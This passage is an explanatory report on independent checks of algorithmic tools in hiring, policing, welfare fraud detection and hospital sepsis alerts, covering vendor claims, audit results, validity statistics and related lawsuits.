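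A personality profile inferred from text predicts job performance only if the text reveals the trait and the trait matters for the job. Résumé ranking may not involve predicting performance at all, since a résumé can closely match a job advertisement because the applicant copied its wording.

### What vendors disclosed

Raghavan and colleagues started with 322 recruitment companies and found 18 that sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants and described them in enough detail to study. In April 2019 they read each company's website and white papers and watched its webinars. Eleven of the 18 used questions, six analysed video and six used games; some offered more than one type.

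Thirteen of the 18 vendors published nothing about validation. Two said they had validated their products but gave no details, one described its process, and pymetrics, which sells games, offered a small case study. Only Good & Co. published fairly rigorous studies, and those covered its personality questions, not the algorithm that recommended candidates for "culture fit". By contrast, 15 of the 18 mentioned bias. Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public material and did not ask for demonstrations, so some vendors may have shown customers more.

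They suggest that American law helps explain the difference. Federal guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a hiring test is valid. Scores can correlate with results such as sales, the test can resemble the work (as a coding exercise does for a programmer), or it can measure a trait the job needs. But the guidelines require this evidence only if the test selects some groups at much lower rates than others. So if a vendor adjusts its model to pass the four-fifths rule, its customers don't legally have to show that the model works.

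### Scores that change when the applicant does not

Retorio, a company in Munich, sold software that scored applicants on five personality traits from a short video. Its founders told Munich Startup that the video was enough to "reliably recognize" important traits. In 2021, journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested the software with several hundred clips, changing only one thing in each comparison. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains that an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits, and that video producers digitally altered recordings of a more diverse group.

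Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated the actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian man as much more conscientious with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than in front of a plain wall. When the producers darkened a Black woman's video, it rated her as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound made little difference. Retorio replied that such things also affect an ordinary interview, which is true, but employers buy software like this partly to avoid interviewers' snap impressions.

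In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues ran a more systematic audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from text. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, bought ordinary subscriptions, and submitted different versions of the students' résumés and LinkedIn profiles. They then calculated the correlation between the resulting two sets of scores for each trait. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, psychologists recommend a correlation of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

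| What changed | Crystal, range across traits | Humantic AI, range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | Above 0.98 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| Same résumé, a month later | Identical scores | Above 0.96 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

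Some of these changes are not just noise. Students may have rewritten their LinkedIn profiles over several months, and Humantic AI scored the résumés with added addresses about four months after the others. But a résumé's file format should not affect a personality score. Crystal's "steadiness" score roughly doubled for two students and roughly halved for two others when their résumés were saved as PDFs.

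Rhea and colleagues also found why adding a LinkedIn address affected Humantic AI's profiles so much. When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, the system permanently linked them. It then produced the same profile for any later document with that email address, even an otherwise blank page. In one case it linked a student's LinkedIn page to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference.

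Humantic AI and Crystal both report scores on DiSC, a personality model that its publisher does not recommend for screening applicants. Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal advertised 80%, but neither explained in any detail how it had measured accuracy.

### Why instability limits validity

Suppose two versions of a score each reflect a real trait plus errors of their own, and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between the versions is then:

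r₁₂ = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each version with the trait. For Crystal's dominance score, the correlation between the résumé and LinkedIn versions was 0.23. If both versions were equally good, each would have a correlation of √0.23, or 0.48, with real dominance. If the LinkedIn version were excellent, at 0.90, the résumé version could reach only 0.26. At least one of the two must be poor, yet the product lets employers rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn page.

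The score would be even more weakly related to job performance. If dominance correlated at 0.30 with sales, a score that correlated at 0.48 with dominance would correlate at only about 0.14 with sales, assuming that it predicted sales only by measuring dominance. Instability therefore limits how well a score can predict performance. Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither tool is a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. They did not compare any score with job performance, so their audit cannot show how far below that limit the tools fall.

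A stable score may also be worthless, like a count of the letters in each applicant's surname. Only data on how people performed at work can show whether a score predicts job performance.

Some failures are obvious without such data. A reporter spoke German in two automated interviews that were meant to be in English, one using MyInterview's software and the other Curious Thing's. According to *Danke for the Interview*, MyInterview transcribed her answers as English nonsense but rated her a 73% match for the job, and Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for competence in English. MyInterview said its algorithm had inferred her personality from her voice.

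### Language models that rank applicants

Many newer products use a general language model to rate applicants. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two of them, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Two staff members applied using their own work histories, one for a legal job and the other for a technical job. Each submitted the same CV to ten identical listings. Talenteria, which uses OpenAI's models for at least some of its screening, scored the legal applicant from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 and the technical applicant from 1.9 to 3.3.

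The researchers then set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the ten identical legal applications scored below the cutoff, so the same person could be rejected or interviewed by chance. The filter also malfunctioned, moving only two of the ten technical applications to the reject folder when it should have rejected them all. In video interviews, the legal applicant read the same scripted answers each time and received scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

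Both products scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the applicants' own. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the researchers gave ChatGPT the job advertisement and a list of past employers, then left its output unedited. One of these CVs still had a placeholder in square brackets where the degree should have been. The ChatGPT CVs may have scored higher because they repeated words from the advertisement. If so, the scores reflected similarity to the advertisement, which any applicant can now produce in a minute with a chatbot.

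Two people's CVs are too few to show how often such errors would change a hiring decision. The tests also used free trials and older models. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since updated its models and scoring, and that recruiters could now override a score. Manatal did not reply. Newer models may well read a CV more accurately and consistently, but a vendor that changes its model needs new evidence, because a validation study of the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

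### HireVue after facial analysis

HireVue is the best-known seller of scored video interviews. By early 2021 its platform had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). The company had claimed its tools could measure "cognitive ability", "emotional intelligence" and other qualities. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected to these claims in a 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. EPIC (2021) describes the tools as unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

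In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, a feature that had helped make its product famous but, by the company's own account, contributed little. It had dropped the feature in March 2020, after finding in its own research that language analysis had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value". Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, though, said in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the feature was adding some value, "but it wasn't worth the concern".

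HireVue kept selling automatically scored interviews, now based on applicants' language, along with games and other tests. On the day of the announcement, it released an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing. HireVue quoted the audit's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined one assessment for people at the start of their careers. The quoted conclusion doesn't address whether high scorers became better employees.

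### How well ordinary interviews predict

Psychologists usually report the validity of a hiring method as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer steers the conversation freely. A much-cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of structured interviews at 0.51 and of unstructured ones at 0.38. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered these figures to 0.42 and 0.19 in a 2022 reanalysis.

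The estimates changed because researchers see performance only for people who got the job. If a test has a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and a company hires the 20% with the highest scores, the correlation among those hired is only 0.20 because their scores are so similar. To correct for this, researchers adjust their results upwards, but Sackett and colleagues showed that earlier reviewers had often adjusted them too much. A vendor can use the same adjustment to make a weak result look respectable, so a buyer should also ask for the unadjusted figure.

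A correlation, r, can also be expressed as the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would do the job better. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 50% |
| Unstructured interview, 2022 estimate | 0.19 | 56% |
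| Structured interview, 2022 estimate | 0.42 | 64% |

Hiring software has to predict job performance better than the interview it replaces, which is easier if that interview was a casual chat than if it was well run.

### Studies of automatically scored interviews

The most direct evidence on scored interviews comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (2024), a peer-reviewed paper by the psychologist Josh Liff and colleagues, several of them at HireVue. Their models' scores correlated on average at 0.66 with human raters' scores and at 0.72 with the same applicants' scores on a second attempt. Across samples from five organisations, the average correlation with job outcomes was 0.24, without any upward adjustment.

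By the formula above, a correlation of 0.24 gives a 58% chance of picking the better of two workers. That is better than "an elaborate random number generator" would do, although Narayanan used that phrase for software that judged body language and speech patterns. It still falls far short of telling an employer who will succeed. The 0.24 is unadjusted, so it can't be compared directly with the adjusted figures for ordinary interviews, and adjustment would probably raise it somewhat. The main weakness is that people with a stake in the product did the research, so it is not the independent audit of validity that Narayanan says vendors have never allowed.

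Academic studies help explain what such models learn. *Beyond traditional interviews* describes models trained on the words, voices and facial expressions of people recorded answering interview questions. The models accounted for 44% of the variation in human ratings of interview performance, but only 12% of the variation in how extraverted and conscientious people said they were. Louis Hickman and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2022 study of mock interviews, where models trained on interviewers' impressions of personality were more valid than those trained on interviewees' own reports.

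The software is therefore better at reproducing the impression someone makes than at detecting what that person is like. This may still be useful, because impressions from a structured interview predict performance. An R² of 0.44 corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. If structured ratings have a correlation of 0.42 with performance and the model predicts performance only by imitating those ratings, its correlation with performance would be 0.66 × 0.42, or about 0.28. This is close to what Liff and colleagues measured. Such a model would do somewhat worse than the interviewers it copies, but it could score thousands of applicants the company had no time to interview.

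### Experiments with job tests and résumés

The strongest evidence in favour of hiring algorithms comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. Applicants answered questions about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The companies adopted the test at different times and places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

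Managers could ignore the rating, and Hoffman, Kahn and Li counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicants they had to choose from were similar. If these managers had noticed something the test missed, they should have ended up with better workers. Green applicants who were passed over for a yellow one and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen first.

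Meehl and Dawes reported the same result for clinicians and admissions committees, and this study found it in real hiring decisions. However, the researchers mainly measured how long people stayed, which matters a great deal in jobs with high turnover but is not the same as doing the job well. The test also relied mostly on answers to relevant questions, so its success is only weak evidence about software that analyses faces or tweets.

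*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2018), by the economist Bo Cowgill, reports an experiment in résumé screening for white-collar jobs. The applicants a machine learning model chose for interview were 14% more likely than those chosen by people to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The model had learned from the company's past decisions. Cowgill argues that the human screeners were inconsistent, so they sometimes gave a chance to unusual applicants, and the model could learn from those cases. At a company whose screeners had always rejected such applicants, the model would have had no data to correct for that bias.

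Another experiment often cited in this debate does not test prediction. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. The last two increases are almost the same, so people who started work were about as likely to stay for 30 days whether a human or an AI had interviewed them.

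The AI interviewer got more job-related information out of applicants, and people made the predictions. An employer could do the same without using software to score anyone. The result also suggests that some of the benefit that vendors attribute to scoring may come from asking every applicant the same sensible questions.

### Workday and other disputes in 2026

Independent researchers have begun to examine hiring decisions from products in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) covers many employers that used pymetrics' games, and its authors describe it as the first study of decisions by one vendor's deployed software across several employers. They found that 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Employers typically rejected people whom the software did not recommend. A bias check before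 release therefore does not guarantee fair results afterwards. These figures do not measure how well the games predict job performance.

The largest lawsuit concerns Workday, whose personnel software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, June 2026).

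On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that collective and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features at issue. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the people in the collective. The court will hold a hearing on the class action in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

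The case is about discrimination, and the court has not ruled on whether the features identify good employees. It may have to later, because if plaintiffs prove that a hiring method disadvantages a group, the usual defence is that the method is valid and necessary for the business. That defence would require evidence that few vendors have published. Applicants are also suing Eightfold, another seller of scoring software. Built In reports their argument that its scores amount to background reports under a 1970 credit-reporting law. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to see their reports and dispute mistakes.

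### What a vendor would have to publish

A convincing study would cover one named job and one fixed version of the software. The vendor would score every applicant but keep the scores secret until the results were in, while the employer hired by its usual method. Some low scorers would then get jobs, and the scores could not influence supervisors' reviews.

The study would also need enough people. With 50 hires, a measured correlation of 0.24 could reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.5. About 400 hires would narrow the range to roughly 0.15 to 0.33. A large retailer or call centre hires that many people in a few months, but a small company never will, so vendors would have to pool results from several customers with similar jobs. They would also have to report the results for every customer that took part, since a vendor with 20 customers could otherwise publish only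 the best three.

The same applicants should also complete a simple benchmark assessment, such as a structured interview or a short form whose items count equally. A tool with a correlation of 0.24 with job performance would be a bad replacement for a structured interview with a correlation of 0.42. It could still be a good way to decide whom to interview if the alternative is a recruiter who skims each résumé for a few seconds. Reporting results separately by sex, ethnicity and age would show whether the software ranks some groups less accurately than others, which the four-fifths rule does not detect.

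Repeating the tests by Rhea and colleagues and by Privacy International would cost far less than a study of job performance. A vendor could submit the same application 100 times, in different file formats and with different backgrounds, and publish how often the result crosses a typical threshold. It could do this within a day for every new version of its software, long before anyone knows how the new employees have performed.

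## How tools for police, welfare offices and hospitals performed when checked

Outsiders can sometimes check the tools that public agencies and hospitals use more easily than hiring software, because crimes, benefit investigations and diagnoses leave records. Journalists, auditors and academics have obtained some of these records and compared them with the predictions. The results range from burglary forecasts that were correct about one time in a thousand to a model that identified people with 106 times the average risk of being shot.

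### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold software that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes would happen. The software scored places rather than people, and police departments bought it to decide where to send patrols. The company's website quoted a police sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, who said a restaurant had been robbed 10 feet from a predicted location.

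The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield with crimes reported to its police between February and December 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet square and a shift of just over 11 hours. The reporters counted a prediction as correct if someone reported that type of crime in the box during the shift. They enlarged the boxes slightly to avoid undercounting correct predictions.

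The reporters also had to allow for patrols, because an officer who deters a crime makes a good prediction look wrong. Of the 38 police departments they asked, only Plainfield provided enough data on where officers had been. Its officers had visited just 129 of the predicted boxes, and the department said those visits were coincidental. The reporters left those predictions out.

Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or less than half of one percent, were correct. The last row of the table is a rough calculation based on an area of six square miles for Plainfield.

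| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Predictions that matched a reported crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Most of the city's area and time the predictions could have covered | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That is about right for burglary, where the software predicted eight of the 116 crimes and random boxes would have matched about four, but too harsh for robbery and assault, where it predicted 20 crimes and random boxes would have matched about three. A robbery in any one box during any one shift is so unlikely that even very good forecasts would usually be wrong, so a success rate of 0.6% does not by itself mean the software failed.

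But police officers already know a lot about where crime happens, so darts are a weak benchmark. In one Seattle study the reporters cite, half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A map of the previous year's robberies might have predicted crime as well as Geolitica, but the reporters did not test one. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, wrote in a master's thesis that many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

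Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of Geolitica's software and $15,500 for an extension, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). A police captain said the department had hardly used the software and could have spent the money on a summer mentoring programme. Geolitica did not respond to the findings. It planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes.

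Results from one small city are weak evidence about crime forecasting in general, and two earlier field experiments gave conflicting results. In one, reported in a paper co-written by developers of such software, the program identified risky places better than police analysts did, and crime fell. In the other, patrols based on predictions reduced property crime no more than ordinary patrols of known hot spots.

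### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Chicago Police Department began scoring people in 2012, using $3.8 million in federal grants. Its Strategic Subject List was meant to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. The first version considered only how many people arrested alongside a person had later been killed, and how many killings there had been among people arrested alongside those associates. Police staff reviewed the results and, in March 2013, sent district commanders a list of 426 names with almost no guidance on what to do about them.

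In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, followed those 426 people for a year. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list. The list therefore left out more than 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed.

Still, a death rate of 0.7% was nearly 50 times the rate for the whole city. Much of that difference did not depend on the detailed scores, since the death rate was already 0.36% among the 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. The rate for people on the list was about twice that, though an estimate based on three deaths is very uncertain.

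Saunders and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether being on the list made people safer. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and found no difference in their chance of being shot or killed. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine of them were. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects.

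The Chicago Police Department replied in a press release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It correctly noted that the researchers had evaluated how officers used the list, not how accurate the model was. It added that it was now using version 5, which was "more than 3 times as accurate", and that repeated evaluations had confirmed the model's accuracy. The model's developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a very good result, but it came from the developers themselves.

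The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated the later versions, 2 to 5. By the time RAND published its study of version 1, the police were already using a later version, so the study could show little about the scores officers were using.

The inspector general also found serious problems with the data. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone arrested or shot in that period kept an old score or had none. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. The system scored nearly 400,000 people arrested in the previous four years, even for minor offences, but gave no score to shooting victims who had never been arrested. One commander believed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members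 or associates, but police records confirmed 16.3% as members. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

### Predicting who will be shot

A later Chicago model gives much better evidence that police records can identify people at high risk of being shot. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used 1,411 facts about each person, including age, past arrests, past injuries and connections to other people in police records. They trained the model on data from earlier years, then tested its predictions for the 18 months from April 2018 on 327,181 people who had recently been arrested or had reported at least two crimes against them.

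The last column of the table shows how many victims a programme would save if it enrolled 500 people from each group and halved their risk.

| Group | People | Shot within 18 months | Share shot | Victims saved per 500 enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chicago residents | 2.7 million | 4,244 | 0.16% | 0.4 |
| People the model scored | 327,181 | 2,827 | 0.9% | 2 |
| 4,244 highest scores | 4,244 | about 488 | 11.5% | 29 |
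| 500 highest scores | 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 41 |

Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 417 were not shot. But a programme that enrolled these 500 would do about 100 times as much good as one that enrolled 500 residents at random. Shootings are so rare that someone can face many times the average risk and still be unlikely to be shot. Heller and colleagues estimate that halving the risk for these 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person, because a shooting does so much harm. An unneeded offer of help does little harm, but the researchers warn against using the predictions for law enforcement.

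Even with good ranking, the model could also help prevent only a small share of the city's shootings. The 500 people accounted for only 2% of all victims, so halving their risk would prevent about 1% of shootings. The model could not score a third of the city's victims because they had too little recent contact with the police.

This success came largely from predicting who would be shot instead of who would be arrested for a shooting. Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings in the early 2010s, so arrests depend as much on police work as on who fired. By contrast, most people who are shot go to hospital, and Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds to the police. The predicted risks were about right on average for Black, white and Hispanic people, even though Black residents are heavily over-represented in police records.

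Among the 4,244 people with the highest scores, the machine learning model found 45 more victims than an ordinary regression did, or about 10% more. The gap was about the same when both methods used only the ten most useful facts. Finding 45 more shooting victims matters in a city trying to prevent shootings, but a regression with ten inputs would have captured most of the benefit.

The researchers used a closely related model to help choose participants for READI Chicago, which offered men a job, therapy and other support. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports on a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men, some selected by the model and others referred by outreach workers. The control group had 11 shooting or homicide victimisations per 100 men within 20 months, so both methods found men in great danger. The programme did not have a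 statistically significant effect on the trial's main measure of serious violence.

### Fraud detection in the Netherlands

Welfare fraud detection can go wrong in the prediction, in the data or in how officials treat the people they flag. Three Dutch cases involve different combinations of these problems.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the reviewers received no explanation of why the model had flagged someone. The authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

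A model that discriminated by nationality made things worse, but much of the damage would have happened without it. Many accusations began when investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped payments to all its customers. The authority also demanded a full year's benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, and for years the courts upheld this. Even if the model had had perfect precision, flagging only parents whose paperwork contained a mistake, families would still have faced ruinous debts over trivial errors with no effective way to appeal.

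In Rotterdam, the problem was more with the data and the prediction. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine learning model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare and decide whom to investigate. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including how long their last relationship had lasted and a caseworker's opinion of their ability to influence others. The reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score, and that the model did little better than choosing people at random.

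The city had trained the tool on 12,707 past investigations, which contain little information about people whom officials never thought of investigating. Adding hundreds of inputs cannot fix this gap, and inputs based on caseworkers' impressions may simply add the caseworkers' prejudices to the score. A fairer appeals process would have helped people whom the city wrongly investigated, but it wouldn't have improved the ranking.

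Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The model used only 15 inputs and left out nationality and other demographic facts. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project. Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data, which largely removed the gap.

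In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on real applications for three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also would not have reduced the number of investigations or found more genuine problems than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it. This failure is better evidence about prediction than the childcare scandal, because Amsterdam had dealt with many of the obvious faults and tested the tool before relying on it. It also shows that a correction that works on past cases may not work on new ones. But a three-month trial of one model with 15 inputs cannot show that nobody could predict which applications contain errors.

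### Britain's models for checking benefit claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that helps choose which claims staff should review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026).

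Since 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments to new claimants. Staff review the requests that the model rates as high-risk and decide whether to pay. The department reported in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk, and that it had contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of advances fraud.

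The comparison with random selection is well designed because the department mixes randomly chosen requests in with the high-risk ones and staff don't know which are which, so a high score can't influence their decision. But you can't tell from the ratio alone how many of the flagged claimants are honest. If 2% of random requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged ones would be, so most flagged claimants would be honest. If 20% of random requests were fraudulent, most flagged requests would be too.

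In a December 2025 letter to the parliamentary committee that oversees public spending, the department's most senior official, Peter Schofield, said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. At that rate, the model led to roughly one rejection for every 600 advances. Schofield credited the much larger fall in fraud since 2020 to the department's controls as a whole. He also said the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact share of requests that are fraudulent, so nobody can calculate what proportion of fraudulent requests the model catches.

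The department's fairness check also found that the model flagged people in some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, though staff were less likely to reject the older groups' requests. More honest claimants in those groups therefore went through a review. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups. The department treated this as another inconsistency, but a model that works equally well for both groups and finds more fraud in one would be expected to show equal rejection rates. Those equal rates do not rule out bias among the staff, because staff decisions are the only measure of whether a request was fraudulent.

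The model did little harm to most honest claimants. The median delay for a flagged request that staff approved was one day, and a rejected applicant could apply again. By contrast, a flag in the Dutch scandal could end in a debt of tens of thousands of euros. Despite the limited harm in the UK, the parliamentary committee concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning" (quoted in Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The committee's chair called for departments to be open about where they use such models (Trendall 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

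Little information is public so far. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023 and how many of those referrals had been upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true if the department does not count staff reviews as fraud investigations. The answer gave no figures for the advances model, but its list of the department's measures against fraud and error included the reviews for which the new model is now being tested.

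The new test could be more informative if the department again mixed in random cases and published the share of incorrect claims in each group. The department would also need to report overpayments and underpayments separately, because a review helps a claimant who turns out to be owed money.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Hospitals across the United States adopted a product for predicting sepsis before outsiders had published a thorough check of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save a patient's life. Doctors can usually confirm it within days, so how well a tool predicts sepsis is little evidence of whether anyone can predict an arrest or a career.

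The product came from Epic, the country's largest seller of electronic medical records. Epic reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63, which they published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

| At the alert threshold the Michigan hospital used | |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
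| Stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert (recall) | 33% |
| Alerts followed by sepsis (precision) | 12% |
| Sepsis cases the tool flagged that doctors had not treated promptly | 183 (7%) |

The last row shows what the tool added to doctors' own judgement. The hospital would have had to deal with almost 7,000 alerts to find 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have treated late. That might still be worthwhile if a nurse could check each alert in a minute, but staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

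Epic objected that hospitals should adjust the threshold to suit their own patients, but changing the threshold would not change the AUC. Patrick Lyons and colleagues later tested the tool at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the hospital.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from timing. The tool's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the tool on about 77,000 patients. Its AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The tool did about as well as chance when they included only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood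 test for infection. An alert that arrives after the doctor has acted can improve the accuracy figures without helping the patient. This resembles data leakage, an error in which information unavailable at the time of prediction inflates a model's measured accuracy.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis tool in 2022. According to the medical news site STAT, the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Those changes address the main criticisms. The Michigan and nine-hospital studies tested the original version, so their low figures do not show how well the revised one works.

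Another sepsis tool did much better. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and tracked its live use at five hospitals, rather than testing it on old records. The system identified 82% of sepsis cases. Doctors or nurses looked at 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Roy Adams and colleagues, in one of the resulting papers (*Nature Medicine*, 2022), studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not.

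The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but they did not randomly assign which patients got a prompt response. Staff may have confirmed alerts fastest for the patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in a company that sells the system. Even so, the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases in working hospitals, which is strong evidence that Epic's early results are not the limit of what software can do about sepsis.

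### When a tool predicts the wrong thing well

Optum's algorithm, which selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, failed in a different way. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tested it on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

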